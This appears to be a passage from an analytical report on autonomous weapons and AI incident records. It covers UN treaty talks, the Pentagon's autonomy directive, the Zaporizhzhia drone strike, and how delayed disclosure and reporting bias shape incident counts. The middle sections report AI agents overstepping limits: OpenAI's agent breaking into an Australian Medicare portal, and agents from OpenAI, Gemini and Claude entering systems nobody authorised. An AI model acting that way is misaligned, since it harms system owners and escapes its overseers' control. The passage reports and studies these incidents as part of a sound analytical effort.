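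The previous review conference, in December 2021, also ended with a promise to "elaborate". It gave states 10 days of meetings in 2022 to consider "possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The new mandate is stronger because it lasts two years, refers to an instrument and follows an agreement among experts on what such an instrument might contain. But in the five years between the two conferences, Ukraine and Russia both began testing drones that select their own targets.

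Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day over the role of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. No other state supported its demand, according to IBTimes UK. Campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

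The United States also opposes binding rules and proposed drafting non-binding guidelines over five years. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept.

Most states want a treaty. In October, 163 voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Geneva conference launch negotiations. Reports disagree about France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists both among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding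 agreement. According to LB.ua, Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one.

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast. The quadcopters reportedly sent to destroy everything near Chasiv Yar would probably fall under both bans. The drone in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case because its apparent targets were propane tanks, not people. It would be illegal under the proposal only if its effects counted as unpredictable or if it broke one of the restrictions, such as a limit on where armies may use such weapons.

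A treaty might still do some good without Russia or the United States. States negotiated the bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule lets any one country block an agreement. But a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the countries that stayed out, including some of those most likely to use the weapons.

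### The order to update Directive 3000.09

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update.

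The new version may resemble the memorandum, which calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Neither phrase requires a person to approve each target. A commander who orders the launch of a self-targeting drone has respected the chain of command, even if nobody knows which target it will hit. The change could still be small, because "appropriate" judgment in the 2023 wording may already mean very little judgment.

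An update could also widen the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. That definition might bring software similar to Lavender under the same review as a drone, depending on how it treated human approval. Under the current definition, an officer's formal approval is enough to exempt such software from that review.

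### Who could sue an army?

Liability is a weak limit in wartime. Aguirre's proposal would make harm expensive for developers, giving them a reason to build safer systems or to qualify for the safe harbor. But when an army uses a weapon, the developer is often the state or a contractor working under its orders. The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia might win a judgment against Russia in a Ukrainian court, but they would find it very hard to collect the money. A suit against Nvidia would probably fail because it sold a general-purpose computer that someone else built into a weapon.

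If victims can't collect anything, it makes little difference whether the law holds the developer strictly liable or requires victims to prove fault. The safe harbor neither protects nor restrains Russian drone makers. It could still affect civilian companies whose products armies adapt, such as a firm that sells software for tracking a moving cyclist on video. That product is narrow and might well deserve the exemption, but a drone maker could use much the same code to follow a truck.

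The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, most of which are narrow, and does not rely on liability law to deal with them. Anna Hehir, its head of military AI governance, urged states in Geneva not to let Russia or a handful of other governments "hold the future hostage". Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, complained afterward that states had settled for a 14th year of talking about the weapons.

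## What the public record can and cannot show

The public record includes only cases that somebody noticed, understood and decided to publish. A record with few disasters could therefore mean that few happened, or that nobody recognized the others as the work of autonomous systems.

### A self-targeted strike looks like a piloted one

Someone watching a drone dive on a truck can't tell whether a pilot or a classifier chose the truck. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be one setting on a weapon that a pilot can also fly. Investigators have to infer from wreckage whether a drone acted autonomously. Having no way to receive commands is strong evidence that it did, while having no chip suited to AI is strong evidence that it did not choose its own target. Finding such a chip, as in the Russian drones, is much weaker evidence that a drone chose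 its target.

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the drones fell in a city Ukraine controls, that some failed to explode, and that nobody had encrypted the module. If the same drone had hit a trench at the front, or if its makers had encrypted the code, the strike would probably have looked like any other Molniya attack. According to Meduza, Ukraine had found drones with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna before July 6.

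The evidence from Libya is less clear. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces backed by Turkey had possibly used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone operating without a data link, to hunt retreating soldiers. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the panel did not say for certain that the drones had killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The head of Turkey's defense industry agency also denied it, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could attack autonomously. Four years after the UN report, Kallenborn was still describing the attack as an allegation.

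### Recording who gave the order

Inspecting weapons in advance would not solve the problem. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want to restrict autonomous weapons, wrote in a working paper that proving software has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible" (ICRAC 2018). Altmann (2024) gives one reason in *Verification Is Possible*. Even if an army let inspectors read a drone's code, it could load a different version the next day.

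Altmann, a physicist, proposes checking afterward instead, an idea he and Mark Gubrud first put forward in 2013. For each attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Software would compute a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit and that doesn't reveal what the record contains. An international body would collect the hashes. Months later, when the details no longer mattered to the fighting, it would ask for the original records of some attacks and check that they produced the same hashes.

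The scheme would expose an army that edited a record after the attack, but it would be weaker against an army that never made one, because inspectors would first have to learn of the attack from someone else. It also depends on armies agreeing to take part. The method could be useful beyond drones. If the Israeli military had kept similar records of each approval, the time stamps could show whether officers really spent 20 seconds on a name.

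### Unnamed officers and an accidental leak

Target-generation software leaves no physical trace at a strike site, so a bombed house looks the same whether Lavender or an analyst proposed the man inside as a target. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the Israeli military used these tools, even though it drew on officials' statements, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake.

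The organization found the data in May 2024 in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures, the presence of Israeli troops and a running total of attacks. The troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023. The data is useful because it did not come from an anonymous witness, but it appears to concern a different tool, one for monitoring evacuations, so it doesn't confirm what the officers said about Lavender.

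The account of how officers approved names therefore still depends on people whom outsiders can't identify or question. Some of what they said is easier to believe because it makes them look bad. An officer gains little by falsely admitting to spending 20 seconds on a decision to kill someone, although blaming software or superiors could make that officer feel less responsible. The military has a reason to deny the account, and it controls any records that could settle the matter.

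### Companies that investigate their own models

In the cyber cases, by contrast, the source is named and has detailed logs, but it is usually the company whose model was used in the attack. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it would not see a similar campaign that used another company's model or a model the attackers had downloaded. It caught GTG-1002 because the attack went on for so long, and a shorter attack using the same methods might have escaped notice.

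The Medicare breach in Australia shows how much the public record can depend on the company involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government messages. The agent got into the portal on June 19, 2026. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

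The public learned of the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find it and another 29 to report it, and the government took the last 14. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The breach might still be unknown if OpenAI had not searched its records.

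A Ukrainian article about the OpenAI breach in Australia also mentions a May incident in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but one of Anthropic's similar incidents happened in January. In such reports, "first" usually means the first made public.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
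|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | OpenAI's role: late July | About two weeks |
| Drone strike on Zaporizhzhia | July 6, 2026 | Autonomous targeting: August 24 | 49 days |
| GTG-1002 | Detected in mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About two months after detection |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | September 24 | About three months |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May 2026 | By late September | About four months at most |
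| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real system | January 2026 | September 2026 | About eight months |

The date for Hugging Face comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

A delay in disclosure hides a larger share of incidents when they are becoming more common than when they are steady. Suppose the total number of incidents doubles every four months and each takes three months to become public. The public total is then what the true total was three months ago, or 2^(−3/4) = 59 percent of today's, and the other 41 percent of incidents are not yet public. Both figures are invented, but the effect holds for any growth rate.

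### Who gains from which story

Ukraine has reasons to publicize autonomy in Russian weapons, since it gains sympathy when people see Russia as using "killer robots" and it wants foreign companies to keep their chips out of those weapons. But each detail it publishes about an unencrypted module helps Russia hide the next one, and its own tests of self-targeting drones are awkward to disclose because its written policy prohibits them. The public record could therefore exaggerate Russian autonomy and understate Ukrainian autonomy.

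Drone makers want buyers to think their products are highly capable, but they also want to avoid blame for unlawful killings. The company that makes the Kargu-2 had good reason to deny the Libyan attack whether or not it happened. A Ukrainian manufacturer that claims its drones have already killed soldiers by themselves risks blame, but the claim may also help it sell drones.

AI companies have similarly mixed motives. Anthropic could use GTG-1002 to promote AI for cyber defense, but a company has less to promote when its own agents break into somebody's system, and more reason to delay or play down the news. It may still disclose the break-in before somebody else does. Governments also care about timing. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

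A statement is generally better evidence when it hurts the person making it. OpenAI's admission that its agent broke into the portal is strong evidence that the break-in happened. OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records is weaker by itself, though Australia's defense minister also said the portal held no personal medical data.

Several articles about one strike can rest on the same evidence. Meduza's report and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* both summarize the same New York Times investigation. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry, which calls the strike one of the first "confirmed" cases, also relies on news coverage. If the Ukrainian officials were wrong about the code, all of these accounts would be wrong too.

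### How many strikes go unrecognized?

Suppose that investigators recognize a fraction *p* of deadly self-targeted strikes and that *K* such cases are known. The best simple estimate of the true number, *N*, is

*N* = *K* / *p*.

If investigators recognize one strike in twenty, one known case suggests about 20 strikes. That estimate depends entirely on the recognition rate, which is invented here because nobody has measured it. A rate of one in two would suggest about 2 strikes, and one in a hundred would suggest about 100.

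The rate can be low without a cover-up. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a drone comes down where willing investigators can reach it, a 40 percent chance that its computer survives, a 50 percent chance that they can read the code, and a 50 percent chance that somebody publishes the result. Then *p* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, even though no single step is very unlikely. If Russia began encrypting nearly all its modules and the chance of reading the code fell to 5 percent, *p* would drop to one in 200, and a year without new cases would then show very little.

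Chance also affects how many strikes investigators recognize, even if the rate is exactly one in twenty. The probability that they recognize exactly one is 20 percent with 5 strikes, 38 percent with 20 and 15 percent with 60, so one known case is compatible with all three totals. With 20 strikes, the chance that they recognize none is 36 percent, so the lack of any documented deaths before August 2026 was only weak evidence that there had been none.

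The estimate would be too high if the one known case were misidentified. For example, a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable could be mistaken for an autonomous one because it also sends no radio signals, although investigators would probably find the spool.

### What incident databases leave out

Several organizations collect reports of harm involving AI, but their databases have much the same gaps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters. People must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, and record and report it. Those who run the database must then pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. Biases at each stage multiply, much as the four chances do in the drone example.

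Incident totals depend heavily on how people count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218. The OECD's software groups articles published within about four days of one another, so later coverage of the same event can become a separate entry.

According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), incident data reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles stopped being interesting or time ran out. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 percent of the incidents in another database were in the United States. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, warns that reliance on the media leads databases to overrepresent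 large, English-speaking companies. Even for recorded incidents, some uncertainty about the cause and the extent of the harm is unavoidable, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends rather than totals, since a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. They also recommend estimating exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. For example, they estimate that conversations in which a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while all chatbot conversations about self-harm tripled, so the risk per conversation fell.

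This method works poorly for weapons and hacking. Attackers don't announce how often they try, and many failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish even the direction of the trend for cyberattacks. For drones, the reporting bias is also changing, because investigators who have read about Zaporizhzhia will look harder for Nvidia modules. Recognized cases could therefore rise even if Russia launched no more self-targeting drones than before.

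New laws will add only a little to the public record. European and Californian rules require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York's will do so from 2027. But none requires the reports to be published, and the European law exempts military systems.

### Comparing two explanations

Incomplete evidence can still favor one of the two explanations at issue here. The first, premise 3 of the argument from experience, is that narrowness contains harm. The second is that outside limits contain it, such as small warheads or people approving each step.

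A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

*R* = P(observation | outside limits) / P(observation | narrowness).

A ratio *R* above 1 favors outside limits, one below 1 favors narrowness, and one near 1 hardly matters. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by *R*, so someone who starts at even odds (1 to 1) and sees an observation with *R* = 3 ends at 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

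Even a long run of quiet years adds little evidence if narrow systems ran with the usual outside limits in all of them, because narrowness and outside limits both predict few disasters. If the probability of a quiet record over a few such years is 95 percent under narrowness and 90 percent under outside limits, *R* is 0.95. Someone who began at 50 percent for outside limits would drop to about 49 percent.

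Suppose a narrow system runs without an important outside limit. The probability of widespread damage might be 10 percent if narrowness contains harm and 60 percent if outside limits do. Widespread damage would then give *R* = 6 and raise the probability that outside limits contain harm from 50 to 86 percent. Little damage would favor narrowness, giving *R* = 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and lowering that probability from 50 to 31 percent. Either result would be far more informative than the quiet years.

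Two corrections usually bring the ratio closer to 1. The first is for unreliable sources. Suppose a damaging event would lead to a published account 90 percent of the time, but a similar account would appear 30 percent of the time without the event. The probability of seeing such an account is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 under outside limits and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 under narrowness, so *R* falls from 6 to 1.8.

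The second correction is for choosing cases because they went badly. NotPetya is famous for its damage, while people have forgotten many other self-spreading programs. If 20 such programs each had a 10 percent chance of causing widespread damage, the chance that at least one would do so is 88 percent. Finding one disaster among the 20 is then likely under both explanations, and *R* is only about 1.1. How often such programs do widespread damage would be much better evidence than one famous example. (If the claim is that narrow systems never do widespread damage, one example is enough to refute it.)

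The ratios in the table are rough judgments that allow for both corrections.

| Observation | Prediction if narrowness contains harm | Prediction if outside limits contain harm | Direction and rough strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones: no known mass accident from target locks, with pilots choosing the targets | Few accidents | Few accidents | None (*R* about 1) |
| Drones: a self-targeting drone that nobody could recall killed three people in Zaporizhzhia | Little unintended harm | Unintended deaths, but no more than a small warhead can cause | Slightly toward outside limits (1 to 1.5) |
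| Targeting software: strikes on junior militants reportedly multiplied after Lavender replaced slow human work | Little change in scale, since the tool was narrow | A large increase | Toward outside limits (1.5 to 2) |
| Cyber agents: GTG-1002's general model apparently stayed within the chosen targets while people approved key steps | Some spread, since the model was general | Little spread | Slightly toward outside limits (1 to 1.5) |
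| Cyber agents: general models in tests, with nobody approving steps, entered systems nobody had chosen | Failures, since the models were general | Failures, since approval was missing | None (about 1) |
| Older malware: NotPetya spread with nobody able to recall it | Limited damage | Widespread damage | Toward outside limits (1.5 to 3) |

The ratio for Zaporizhzhia is low because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, and because three deaths are not many more than the narrowness explanation would allow. The ratio for Lavender would be higher if the officers' account were easier to check and if the army had not also loosened its rules on civilian deaths. The ratio for GTG-1002 is low because spies have their own reasons to keep an intrusion from spreading, and because Anthropic could see only part of what they did.

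### Evidence that would separate them better

The most useful study would compare narrow and general systems that do similar work and lack the same outside limit. If only the general systems caused widespread harm, that would be strong evidence that narrowness helps contain it. A full record of flights in which an army's drones chose their own targets would also help, but the army would have little reason to publish it.

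The public record on self-driving cars is much better than the one on weapons. American companies must report certain crashes to a federal regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues cite crash filings as an example of harm that analysts can measure directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. Analysts can therefore estimate crashes per mile, but for self-targeting drones they don't know the number of flights or failures.

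Even an excellent crash rate would not by itself show that narrow autonomy kept people safe, because regulation, speed limits and the threat of lawsuits also constrain the cars and the companies that run them. Comparing cities where these constraints differ would be more informative than adding another 200 million miles under the same ones.
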